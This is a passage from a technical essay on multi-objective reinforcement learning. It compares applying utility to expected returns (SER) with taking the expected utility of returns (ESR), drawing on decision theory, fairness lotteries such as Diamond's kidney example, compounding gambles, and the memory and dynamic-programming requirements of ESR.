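The contrast between SER and ESR is less convincing. An employee whose total is exactly 400 scores 0.5, so a schedule that keeps all three employees there scores 1.5. If the third employee always does the most toxic task, the first the middle one and the second the mildest, their monthly totals, ignoring noise, are 1,680, about 190 and 120, and the schedule scores about 1.98. Daily noise largely averages out over a month, so this schedule scores nearly the same under both criteria. Sacrificing the third employee is therefore better than the even rotation under ESR too, and the ESR algorithm evidently did not find the best policy.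 The simulation shows how an S-shaped utility can reward neglecting one person, but it does not show that SER causes the neglect.

The remarks on intermediate timescales are more convincing. Toxicologists also distinguish exposure over about 90 days, and Mertens and colleagues suggest applying utility to the total of three monthly episodes, which is the N-run criterion with N = 3. Kim and colleagues' method can combine two of the levels by applying several utility functions to each episode, averaging the results, and then applying another nonlinear function to the averages.

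### Shared uncertainty

All the results about N runs assume that the runs are independent. If one coin toss settles every run, the average return is either (4,0) or (0,4), so the expected utility is 0 for every N. The SER score is still 2, because the expected return is still (2,2).

The outcomes of different runs can also be correlated. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.75 or 0.25, the agent considers the two equally likely, and it uses the same coin throughout. Any single toss is still as likely to land heads as tails. But a long series will average close to (3,1) or (1,3), so its expected utility approaches 1, which is no better than S. In general, if each run has variance σ² on some objective and any two runs have correlation ρ, the average of N runs has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which approaches ρσ² as N grows.

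The right limit treats the two kinds of chance differently. Let θ stand for everything uncertain that all runs have in common. If the runs are independent once θ is fixed, the expected utility of the average return approaches

E[u(E[G | θ])].

The inner average is over what varies from run to run, and the outer average is over θ. The formula reduces to SER if the returns are independent of θ, and to ESR if θ fully determines them.

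If an operator deploys one policy on a thousand delivery robots, the robots will meet different pedestrians and potholes, and those differences will largely cancel out in the average return. But an error in their shared software affects every robot, and they may also face the same weather, fuel prices and gap between the simulator and real streets. A developer who simulates a million episodes, drawing new conditions for each, may estimate E[G] very accurately, yet the fleet's average return may still be far from it. The developer should instead average the returns within each possible set of shared conditions, apply u to each average, and then average the results over the conditions.

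A similar problem arises in finance for an investor who wants high average final wealth and low variance. This objective is of the SER type because the variance of final wealth X is E[X²] − (E[X])², which makes the objective a nonlinear function of the averages of X and X². The investor's original plan generally stops being optimal once wealth has changed. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-Consistency in the Mean-Variance Problem*, solve this by using the probability distribution of wealth as the state, rather than wealth itself. This distribution changes deterministically under any given investment rule, so the standard method of working backwards from the last period finds the best plan. If initial wealth is known, this is the plan an investor would commit to at the outset.

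They note that the distribution can also represent a continuum of investors with different amounts of wealth. The variance is then the actual spread of their wealth, and SER is used to evaluate a population whose future is certain. But in calculating each new distribution, their model treats each investor as drawing a separate market return. Real investors who hold the same shares gain or lose together, so after a crash they are all poorer and the distribution is no longer the predicted one.

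### Gambles that add up and gambles that compound

In the N-run argument, expected utility over a series can lead to SER. Stuart Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009) starts from an agent that rejects independence and argues that facing many gambles will still push it towards expected utility. The agent has a utility function but may also care about the shape of the distribution, for example by disliking risk. Armstrong replaces independence with two weaker conditions. The agent never prefers a gamble with a positive mean to receiving that mean for certain, and it values a gamble at nearly its mean if the standard deviation is small enough relative to the mean.

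Suppose such an agent can accept or refuse each of n independent gambles, all with mean β > 0 and standard deviations below some bound K.

1. If it accepts them all, the total has a mean of nβ and a standard deviation below K√n.
2. The standard deviation is therefore less than K/(β√n) times the mean, and this ratio falls towards zero as n grows. For any small ε, the agent eventually values the whole collection at more than (1 − ε)nβ.
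3. If it refused more than εn of the gambles, the rest would have a mean below (1 − ε)nβ, and the agent would value them at no more than that.

When the number of gambles n is large enough, the agent must accept nearly all of them. For example, suppose the agent values a gamble at its mean minus its standard deviation, a rule that violates independence. It refuses an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1, because the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. But it accepts a hundred independent gambles of this kind as a package, because their total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

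Armstrong's theorem assumes a utility that adds up from one gamble to the next, so it doesn't settle the choice between SER and ESR. If the user gets a separate utility from each run, the theorem pushes the agent towards ESR. If the returns add up first and the user's utility is a nonlinear function of the total, the theorem doesn't apply to the utilities of single runs, and the N-run argument leads to SER.

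The argument also does not cover choices that an agent faces only once. In *In conclusion* (2009), Armstrong accepts that it does not constrain an agent faced with a single extreme gamble, such as a stranger's promise of an enormous reward that is very unlikely to materialise. For such rare cases, Armstrong favours penalising very large standard deviations.

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) objects that the theorem also fails when returns compound. Suppose each round multiplies an investor's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round and is about 131 times the starting amount after 100 rounds. But a series with 50 gains and 50 losses leaves the investor with about 0.5% of the starting amount. The expected value comes from a few extremely lucky series, so it is a poor guide to what the investor will get, even though there are many independent rounds.

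Commenters replied that expected utility already handles this case. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of wealth satisfies independence and still refuses the gamble, because each round lowers the expected logarithm by about 0.05. The essay's author answered that the two approaches still differ when gains are added to wealth instead of multiplying it, because maximising long-run growth then requires indifference to risk, while an agent with logarithmic utility remains risk-averse. One commenter replied that the difference shrinks when each bet is small relative to wealth.

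The repeated-run argument also works for compounding returns if a designer records each run's return as the change in the logarithm of wealth, because gains that multiply wealth add to its logarithm. Over many independent runs, the average of those changes approaches its expected value, so SER can apply u to something close to what the user will get.

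## The case for giving each side a fair chance

The repeated-run argument gives no reason to toss a coin in a choice that arises only once, but another defence of SER does. If the objectives are the interests of different people, tossing a coin between A and B gives each person a chance, while choosing either option outright leaves one person with none. Diamond made this point in 1967 against Harsanyi's theorem, which relies on the independence axiom to derive a weighted sum of people's utilities.

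### One good and two claimants

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, retell Diamond's example. A government has one unit of an indivisible good, such as a kidney for transplant, and two people have equal claims to it. Giving it to the first person yields (1,0) and to the second (0,1), where each component is one person's benefit. Society considers these outcomes equally good. The independence axiom then implies that a fair coin toss between them is exactly as good as either one. But many people think the toss is better, because it gives both claimants a chance.

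An SER agent can share this preference for the toss. If each component of the vector is one person's expected benefit, the toss gives (½,½), while giving the benefit to the first person outright gives (1,0). Any strictly concave u that treats the two people alike is higher at (½,½) than at (1,0). So is the product of the two components, which is ¼ at (½,½) and 0 at (1,0). An ESR agent that considers (1,0) and (0,1) equally good must be indifferent between the toss and either outcome.

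Epstein and Segal also cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge, Baldwin, said that the crew should have drawn lots, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. The first reason supports SER. The second supports it less strongly, because favouritism leads to unequal outcomes over many decisions, which an ESR agent can also object to.

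Diamond's example has no outcome like S, which gives something to both sides. The example supports preferring the coin to A, but an SER agent whose utility is the smaller component also prefers the coin to S. Someone could agree with Diamond about the kidney and still think two people who could each have 1 for certain should not gamble on 4 or nothing.

### How little fairness it takes

Even a very limited concern for fair chances conflicts with independence. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, consider a chooser who divides money with one other person and faces only sure outcomes and fair coin tosses. Suppose the chooser likes getting 8 while the other person gets 5, written (8,5), at least as much as (7,7). Now suppose a coin toss pays (1000,0) on heads, and the chooser decides whether it pays (8,5) or (7,7) on tails. The chooser may then prefer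 (7,7), because heads is already so unfair to the other person.

Fudenberg and Levine's condition, "ex ante fairness for you", requires only one case of this kind. It doesn't require that equal shares be fair or that the chooser like randomising in general. It conflicts directly with independence because both tosses give the same outcome on heads, and the conflict arises even if independence applies only to 50–50 mixtures. A mirror-image condition, where the chooser becomes greedier on tails because heads is unfair to the chooser, conflicts with independence in the same way.

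An SER agent with the utility m³y, where m is the chooser's expected money and y the other person's, has these preferences. It scores (8,5) at 2,560 and (7,7) at 2,401. The two tosses have expected returns of (504, 2.5) and (503.5, 3.5), and the second scores higher because its y is 40% higher and its m is only 0.1% lower.

Economists have several standard models of how people trade off their own income against fairness, but most cover only outcomes that involve no risk. Fudenberg and Levine examine five and describe two obvious ways to extend them to lotteries. The first, which corresponds to ESR, takes the expected value of the model's utility, and this rules out ex ante fairness. The second, which corresponds to SER, puts expected incomes into the model. This allows ex ante fairness but rules out what they call ex post fairness, which means preferring, for at least some amounts, a coin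 toss in which both people win or lose together to one in which one wins and the other loses. Each person's expected income is the same in both tosses, so SER values the tosses equally.

They prove that the second problem extends well beyond SER. Suppose that the chooser's ranking of lotteries over their own money does not depend on how that money is correlated with the other person's, and that it does not matter how the sides of the coin are labeled.

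1. Let the other person get 0 on heads and 1 on tails. By ex post fairness, the chooser prefers to get 0 on heads and 1 on tails as well, rather than the reverse.
2. Swap the other person's payments. Since correlation does not matter, the chooser still prefers 0 on heads and 1 on tails, although the two people now have opposite fortunes.
3. Relabelling the sides of the coin turns step 2 into a preference for opposite fortunes over shared ones, which contradicts step 1.

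Anyone who cares about ex post fairness must therefore take other people's outcomes into account even when ranking gambles that affect only their own.

### A weaker axiom and a quadratic function

Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions. The first, mixture symmetry, requires that if society is indifferent between two lotteries p and q, it is also indifferent between a mixture of the two that gives p probability α and one that gives q probability α. For example, a one-third chance of p and a two-thirds chance of q must be as good as the reverse. Independence requires this and more, since it makes both mixtures as good as p. The second condition, randomisation preference, conflicts with independence. If society is indifferent between p and q, but one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, society must strictly prefer a fair coin toss between p and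 q to either lottery.

Epstein and Segal assume that each individual maximises expected utility. They also assume continuity and a strong Pareto condition, under which a lottery is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Under these assumptions, society satisfies both new conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function W of people's expected utilities that is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. This is SER with a restriction on the shape of u.

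The quadratic form comes from mixture symmetry. Let x and y be the vectors of expected utilities under p and q. For any quadratic W,

W(αx + (1 − α)y) − W((1 − α)x + αy) = (2α − 1)(W(x) − W(y)).

If society is indifferent between p and q, the right-hand side is zero, so the two mixtures are equally good. Functions that aren't quadratic generally lack this property. For example, if u is the smaller component, (1,5) and (3,1) both score 1. But mixing them with a quarter weight on the first gives (2.5, 2), which scores 2, while a three-quarter weight gives (1.5, 4), which scores 1.5. The product of two components is quadratic and has the property, but the product of three does not. Mixture symmetry therefore excludes many utility functions that SER allows, and people who like fair lotteries may not find it compelling enough to justify excluding them.

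For two people, one family of functions that satisfies the theorem is

W = c(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂, with c at least 0 and below 1,

where U₁ and U₂ are the two expected utilities and both are positive. At c = 0 this is twice the product. As c approaches 1 it approaches the square of the sum, which ranks lotteries as a plain sum does. In Diamond's example it scores c for giving the good outright and (1 + c)/2 for the coin, so the benefit of the coin shrinks to nothing as c approaches 1.

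Epstein and Segal's numerical example has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to divide between two people. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. Social welfare is the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7 and a welfare of 49. Giving the loser of the toss both units of money lowers each person's expected utility to 6.5 and welfare to 42.25. An ESR agent with the same product as its utility gives the loser both units anyway, because the product after the toss is then 10 × 3 = 30 instead of 12 × 2 = 24.

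Harsanyi objected in 1975 that even if randomising had moral value, official lotteries would add nothing to the lottery of birth and life history. Epstein and Segal agree that natural chance can serve the same purpose as a coin toss. Their condition requires a toss only when society is still indifferent between the claimants, and society may not be indifferent if nature has already given each of them a chance. Against Harsanyi, they suppose that surgeons could exchange organs without cost or risk. When someone's organ fails, society could let that person bear the loss or force a randomly chosen healthy person to swap. A utilitarian would be indifferent, but on Epstein and Segal's view the forced swap is worse, because both people have already had their chance. This reply requires the value of a lottery to depend on past chances. They use the same dependence to answer the worry that society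 would want to keep tossing the coin.

### Equal chances and equal outcomes

SER is sensitive to inequality in people's chances, while ESR can be sensitive to inequality in outcomes. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) compares three lotteries over the benefits of two people, Ann and Bob, in two equally likely states. In the table, utility is the smaller component, and the last column is the average of the two scores.

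| Lottery | (Ann, Bob) in state 1 | (Ann, Bob) in state 2 | SER | ESR | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1,0) | (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | (1,0) | (0,1) | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| L3 | (1,1) | (0,0) | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Intuitively, L1 is the worst because Bob has no chance, and L3 is better than L2 because it gives the same chances without leaving one person behind. SER cannot distinguish L2 from L3, and ESR cannot distinguish L1 from L2. A weighted sum of utilities treats all three as equally good. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1997 to take a weighted sum of an ex ante and an ex post criterion. With λ as the weight on chances, this gives

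λu(E[G]) + (1 − λ)E[u(G)].

Any λ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the intuitive order. Fudenberg and Levine also show that such a mix can satisfy both of their fairness conditions.

Diamond's judgement about the kidney therefore does not establish SER, because the mixed criterion matches it for any positive λ. In the example with A, B and S, the mixed criterion gives the coin a score of 2λ and S a score of 1, so it ranks the coin higher only if λ is above ½.

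But Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, object that mixed criteria typically violate both ex ante Pareto and dominance, the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better in every state. Suppose the agent must choose between the coin between A and B and a certain (x,x), which scores x. If x lies between 2λ and 2, the agent violates ex ante Pareto by choosing (x,x), although the coin has a higher expected return on both objectives. If x lies between 0 and 2λ, the agent violates dominance by choosing the coin, although (x,x) is better than both A and B. Every mix that gives weight to both SER and ESR has both problems, whereas SER alone has only the second and ESR alone has only the first.

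Fleurbaey questions whether L2 is better than L1. If a device has Ann's name already written on it as the winner, using it amounts to L1. If the name is Bob's, an impartial evaluator should think the result equally good. Covering the name should not change the evaluation, since it was the same for either name. A coin toss is much like the device with the name covered, because the starting conditions determine how the coin will land. An evaluator who knows that exactly one person will win, and does not care which, can therefore already judge as an all-knowing evaluator would.

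The argument is strong if only the final distribution matters, which Diamond denies. Someone who thinks that Bob is owed a chance can reply that in L1 he never had one, whatever an all-knowing evaluator would say about the result. Fleurbaey does accept tossing a coin to prevent favouritism and to let both people live with some hope until the result is known. An ex post criterion can include that hope in each person's lifetime utility, and then it too can rank L2 above L1.

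### Fairness in multi-objective learning

Reinforcement learning researchers usually build fairness into u. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats each objective as a user and requires a fair solution to be efficient, impartial between users with identical characteristics, and equitable, meaning that a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one counts as an improvement.

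A generalised Gini welfare function satisfies all three. It sorts the returns from smallest to largest and takes a weighted sum, with larger weights on smaller returns. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A and B each score 0.8 and S scores 1. The coin scores 2 when the function applies to expected returns and 0.8 when it applies to each outcome. So the SER agent tosses the coin and the ESR agent takes S, as they do when u is the smaller component.

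Much of this research uses SER. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply Gini welfare to expected returns and argue that randomising can make policies fairer. *FairDICE* (2025) applies a concave function to each objective's expected return and sums the results. If the function is the logarithm, this is Nash welfare, which ranks policies by the product of their expected returns. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use ESR instead. They maximise the expected Nash welfare of the accumulated rewards and show that even approximating the best policy is computationally intractable in general.

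Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, claim that because the welfare function is nonlinear, optimising expected welfare (ESR) cannot ensure fairness, and one must optimise the welfare of expected returns (SER) instead. But nonlinearity implies only that the two objectives differ. If the welfare function is concave, as the Gini function is, the average welfare of the episodes cannot exceed the welfare of the average returns. A policy's SER score is therefore at least as high as its ESR score, but a high SER score does not guarantee high welfare in individual episodes.

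Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, argue that researchers should study fairness under ESR as well. Their example is power plants that supply different neighbourhoods and should serve each one well every day, not just on average. In a small task where u is the product of the two returns, one action yields (5,2) or (3,4) with equal chances and another yields (8,0) or (1,7). The second action scores higher under SER, by 15.75 to 12, and the first scores higher under ESR, by 11 to 3.5. Chouaki and colleagues call the first action fairer because its returns are more balanced in each run. They acknowledge that it has the lower expected return on both objectives, so their choice violates ex ante Pareto.

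Another of their examples shows how much risk SER allows for a small gain. In one version, a safe action yields (10,10) and a risky one yields (0,20) or (20,1) with equal chances. The risky action averages (10, 10.5), so it scores 105 under SER, compared with 100 for the safe action. Under ESR, the risky action scores 10 and the safe action still scores 100.

Their experiment tests whether several agents can learn to be fair in each episode without a central controller. Two or three agents deliver supplies to the same number of household types, and each agent carries enough for four households. The fairness score is the lowest ratio, across household types, of the share served to the best share achievable under a proportional division. After 10 million training steps, the new method reached a median score of about 90%, the same as two baselines: a single controller trained under ESR, and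 a version that assigns one household type to each agent. With two agents, the new method also finished sooner, in under 300 steps compared with about 350 and 400 for the baselines. The results show that agents can learn this behaviour, but they don't show that ESR training made the deliveries fairer, because no baseline was trained under SER.

Kim and colleagues compare the two criteria in a simulation of a taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The ESR policy serves both groups in every episode. The SER policy serves only one randomly chosen group per episode, so the groups are equal only on average. Once the taxi has served the first group three times, the ESR policy switches to the second group, while the SER policy continues with the first. This differs from the kidney case, where somebody has to go without, because the taxi can serve both groups in one episode.

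Kim and colleagues also use their two-level method for a compromise, Balanced Scalarized Return, which treats each objective separately at both levels. As a parameter shifts the curvature from the function applied within episodes to the one applied to the averages, one-group episodes gradually replace balanced ones. Because this criterion depends only on the separate distribution of each objective, it scores L2 and L3 equally, unlike the weighted sum of Ben-Porath and colleagues (adding 1 to every benefit keeps the logarithms finite). It penalises risk to each group but does not distinguish between groups doing well together and doing well at each other's expense.

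### Goals instead of people

Many multi-objective tasks concern goals such as speed and safety, which have no claims of their own. Suppose a car tosses a coin each morning to choose between a fast, dangerous trip and a slow, safe one. On a dangerous morning, the passenger gets no comfort from knowing that the safe trip was equally likely. Bob can accept losing the kidney because the procedure treated him as Ann's equal, but there is no such person when the coin favours speed over safety. The other reasons for lotteries, preventing favouritism and giving people hope, don't apply to goals either.

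Epstein and Segal's own condition has the same limit. It calls for a toss only when one individual strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q. A passenger who wants both speed and safety is only one individual, so the condition never applies. They also write that their case for letting past chances affect present choices is much stronger for social than for individual preferences. Their theorem would still hold with goals in place of people, because the mathematics requires only that there be several rankings and that each obey expected utility. But the user would need some other reason to accept randomisation preference.

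The best reply is that different goals often represent the interests of different people. Speed may benefit the passenger while safety protects pedestrians, and a taxi company's separate targets for two districts represent the interests of each district's residents. Chouaki and colleagues cite evidence that ride-sharing systems trained on a single reward can discriminate against passengers who need more time to board, such as wheelchair users. Diamond's argument can apply in such cases, provided that each component measures how much the people it represents benefit and that those people have equal claims. A passenger's claim to arrive five minutes earlier is weaker than a pedestrian's claim not to be hit, so the second condition is not met there.

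Safety also often matters in each episode separately. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to move forward with little effort, and it fell in 21.3% of episodes. When they added a utility that penalised a poor safety record within each episode, falls dropped to 1.7%. They did not test a penalty on the average safety record, so rewarding safety in any form may have been enough to produce the improvement. But an average would let very stable episodes make up for falls, which a user who wants the robot to stay upright has no reason to accept.

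## The case for applying utility to outcomes

A patient also has reason to reject averages. Suppose the two objectives are relief from symptoms and freedom from side effects, and a drug produces A or B with equal chances. The average result across a hospital's patients is (2,2), but no patient gets that result. Half get relief with severe side effects, and the other half get neither relief nor side effects. A patient who would rather have S gains nothing from other people's results balancing out. Mertens and colleagues put this in terms of time, saying that someone who undergoes a treatment once never has enough runs to reach the average.

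The same applies to other decisions that people cannot repeat or undo. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* (Chouaki, Beynier et al., 2026) points out that a rescue robot usually gets one mission in a given environment, a government cannot recover a budget it has spent, and the world will have to live with its response to climate change.

SER and ESR can differ widely in the fishing task that Roijers and colleagues describe. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the agent tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to spend the whole episode fishing or to walk to the woods and gather wood. It averages 0.5 fish and 4.05 pieces of wood, which gives an SER score of 0.5. But no episode produces a grilled fish, so the ESR score is 0.

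The single-run argument shows that a policy can score well under SER because of a return that no episode yields, but it does not show that the agent should average the utilities of the returns that do occur. A patient who compared treatments by their worst or median results would also be judging outcomes. The argument for using the average instead comes from the independence axiom.

### A gamble whose every result is worse

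The SER agent's preference for the coin toss over S violates dominance, because the agent scores both results of the toss at 0 and S at 1. It would even turn down a guaranteed (1.9, 1.9) for the toss, and afterwards it would prefer (0.1, 0.1) to either result. ESR cannot produce this pattern, because the average of two scores below 1 is also below 1.

Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* defends independence with a similar example. You can bet on heads or tails. A correct bet pays $10,000 for heads and $100 for tails, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is also a 3% chance that the host has been called away and the game is off. Heads is the better bet if the game goes ahead, and the bet makes no difference if it doesn't, so you should bet on heads without knowing which is true. More generally, if one possible piece of news would make an option more attractive and the alternative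 would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. Fallenstein compares this to the rule that no experiment can make a hypothesis more likely whatever the result.

A defender of SER can reject the comparison. A probability must equal the average of the values it may take after the news arrives, but the dispute is about whether the value of an option must do so too. *On The Independence Axiom* considers Peter Hammond's argument from choices made in stages the best case for the axiom, but replies that an agent faces the whole distribution and may judge it as a whole. Its main example is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain one million euros to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Independence forbids this combination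 because the two pairs differ only in a shared 89% chance, which pays one million in the first pair and nothing in the second. The essay considers the combination rational because only the first choice involves giving up a certainty.

However, someone can accept the usual choices in the Allais paradox and still find no merit in SER. With a single objective and an increasing u, an SER agent maximises expected money. It therefore takes the riskier option both times, since 1.39 million is more than 1 million and 0.5 million is more than 0.11 million.

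The defender can also reply, as Diamond does, that the chance itself has value, and that comparing S with each result separately leaves this out. But if a person who loses a fair toss is better off for having had the chance, that benefit still exists after the toss. The outcome can then include it, so "A after a fair toss" is better than "A by outright choice".

### Writing fairness into the outcome

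Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, takes this approach to Diamond's kidney example, counting unfair treatment as one of the harms in an outcome.

Fallenstein does the same for a parent who has one old car to give to one of two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. Suppose the parent assigns a utility of 11 to "a child gets the car by a coin toss" and 10 to "a child gets the car by my choice", whichever child it is. The toss has an expected utility of 11 and a direct choice has 10, so the parent prefers the toss and still satisfies independence.

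Fallenstein also tests whether the parent wants equal probabilities. Suppose the parent could instead ask the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, and considers either answer equally likely. Each child again has a probability of one half, but few parents would think this as good as tossing a coin. So they must value something else about the procedure, such as its impartiality. Both procedures give expected benefits of (½,½), so an SER agent that considers only those benefits cannot distinguish between them, but an agent that records the procedure in the outcome can.

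The obvious objection is that redescribing outcomes can make any behaviour consistent. Fallenstein raises it with the example of a manager, Alice, who gives an employee a larger bonus because she could have recommended him for a better project and decided not to. If "a bonus after a missed recommendation" is a separate outcome, it seems that none of her choices could be inconsistent. Fallenstein replies that Alice may care about anything, but there are many things she does not care about, and the axioms constrain her choices once she leaves those out of the outcomes. Fallenstein also requires preferences to concern features of the world, regardless of which agent is acting.

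Suppose a fair toss adds a fixed bonus c to the utility of whatever results. The toss between A and B then scores c, so an agent with c above 1 prefers it to S. But the toss between S and B scores 0.5 + c, which is higher whatever the value of c. A fixed bonus can therefore justify the SER agent's choice to toss the coin instead of taking S, but not its reversal, in which replacing S with A makes a toss better.

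A defender might answer that only the toss between A and B is fair, because only that toss gives the two sides equal expected returns. If the bonus applies to that toss alone, any c above ½ restores the reversal. But the description of A must now include the odds and the prize that the agent missed. If every outcome includes its whole lottery, no two lotteries share a prize, so independence no longer constrains how the agent ranks them. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) raises a related difficulty. People often judge what happened by what might have happened instead, so it is unclear why their preferences over single courses of events should satisfy independence.

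Broome keeps the axiom from becoming empty by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The dispute is then about whether there are reasons to distinguish outcomes. A kidney patient who lost a fair draw was treated differently from one whom the doctors ignored, which is a reason to distinguish their outcomes. There is no such reason if the objectives are goals such as speed and safety.

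Redescription also has a technical drawback. *VNM expected utility theory*, by the pseudonymous Academian, points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the agent does not care where the probabilities come from. The theorem needs a ranking of all lotteries over the outcomes, including one that gives "the son gets the car by a fair toss" for certain. That lottery is impossible, because a fair toss cannot guarantee that the son wins. Academian mentions a theory by Ethan Bolker that avoids the assumption, but Bolker's theory determines utilities less precisely.

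### A wish too weak to pay for

Academian prefers to leave the outcomes alone and interpret the axioms as applying only to strong preferences, meaning those for which the agent would give up some probability of getting something important. A parent who is indifferent in this sense between the son and the daughter getting the car may still like the idea of a coin toss. The axioms require only that the parent would not give up any chance of a child getting the car in order to have the toss. For example, the parent could not prefer a procedure that gives each child a 49% chance, with a 2% chance that nobody gets the car, to simply giving it to one of them. Academian finds this reasonable, since the parent can give the car to the son now and favour the daughter later.

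The wish for a toss is then a tie-breaker. It still violates independence if it counts as a full preference, but it never affects a choice in which anything else is at stake. This plausibly describes many people's attitude to coin tosses.

An SER agent will accept a large risk of losing the car to give both children a chance at it, so its wish for fairness is more than a tie-breaker. Suppose each child's expected benefit is one objective and u is the smaller component. Giving the car to one child scores 0, while a lottery that gives each child a 1% chance and otherwise destroys the car scores 0.01, so the agent prefers the lottery. If u is instead the sum of square roots, the agent accepts up to a 50% chance of losing the car. Someone who wants fairness only as a tie-breaker should therefore use ESR and toss a coin when two options tie.

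### Remembering past rewards

The main practical drawback of ESR is that the agent has to keep track of the rewards it has received. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, illustrate this with a two-step task. The first step yields (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step, the agent chooses between (4,0) and (0,4). Utility is the smaller component of the total.

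An agent that remembers the first reward picks the other one and always ends with (4,4), so it scores 4. An agent that sees only the current state picks the wrong reward half the time and ends with (8,0) or (0,8), which both have a utility of 0, so it scores 2 on average. Randomising does not help. Under SER, memory is unnecessary, and tossing a coin at the second step also scores 4.

Researchers call the combination of the current state and the accumulated reward an augmented state. An agent whose choice depends on past rewards can still satisfy independence, because the axiom concerns prizes that the agent might have received but did not, and the rewards it did receive are part of its outcome. After a first reward of (4,0), the agent chooses between totals of (4,4) and (8,0), and after (0,4) it chooses between (4,4) and (0,8). It ranks (4,4) first both times. Its utilities for totals never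 change, and neither choice depends on what the other first reward would have led to.

Pitis gives a different example of memory that is compatible with the axiom. An agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding up the two discounted totals gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
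| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent repeats the same calculation tomorrow, it will put off work again and end up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis assumes that each objective's ranking and the combined ranking all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, so that the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the combined ranking must also rank two options equally whenever every objective's ranking does. When discount factors can differ, no combined ranking that depends only on the current state meets all these conditions, except in degenerate cases. The conditions can all hold if the weights depend on the past, with the agent multiplying each objective's weight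 by that objective's discount factor at each step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 2.70, and playing another day first scores 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

This agent needs to remember only one number per objective. The number reflects past discounting, not past reward, and the agent combines its objectives linearly, so the theorem does not cover ESR with a nonlinear u. But it confirms that an agent can satisfy independence while its choices depend on its history.

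### Finding a good ESR policy

A single-objective agent can find its best policy by working backwards with the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the average value of the next state. This fails with a nonlinear u because the utility of a total is generally not the sum of the utilities of its parts. Suppose utility is the product of two totals and the agent can still add either (1,1) or (10,0). If the agent has (0,0) so far, (1,1) is better, with a utility of 1 rather than 0. But if it already has (0,10), its totals would be (1,11) or (10,10), so (10,0) is better, with a utility of 100 rather than 11.

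Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, extend the equation by adding the accumulated return R and the number of remaining steps t. Without discounting, it is

V(s, R, 0) = u(R)

V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1),

where the sum is over possible next states s′. The first line applies u once, at the end, to the whole total. The second line adds each new reward to R and picks the action with the highest average value over next states. The equation averages only utilities, so it maximises E[u(G)] for any u. In Vamplew and Foale's task, the value before the last step is 4 whether R is (4,0) or (0,4), since the agent can reach (4,4) from both. The value at the start is therefore also 4.

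The disadvantage is that the agent needs a value for every combination of state, accumulated return and remaining time. Peng and colleagues round returns to a grid to limit the number of combinations. With 100 steps and a grid spacing of 1, the grid has roughly 10,000 points for two objectives and 10 billion for five. In their simulated taxi task with five groups of passengers, the method scored 2.3 on the geometric mean of the groups' totals, compared with 1.2 for the best alternative. But the method does not always find the best policy in practice. With two groups and the smaller total as utility, it scored 3.0, while a simple policy that switches between groups scored 4.1.

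Violating dominance also creates a computational problem. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) examines which criteria an agent can optimise by working backwards with whole distributions of returns. One requirement is that if a policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must remain so when chance picks the starting point. Every expected utility meets this requirement, but SER fails it because S beats A from one starting point and B from another, yet loses when a coin flip picks the starting point. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that for any criterion that fails the requirement, there is a task in which choosing the best next action at each step gives a suboptimal policy, even if the agent starts from the optimal distribution of returns.

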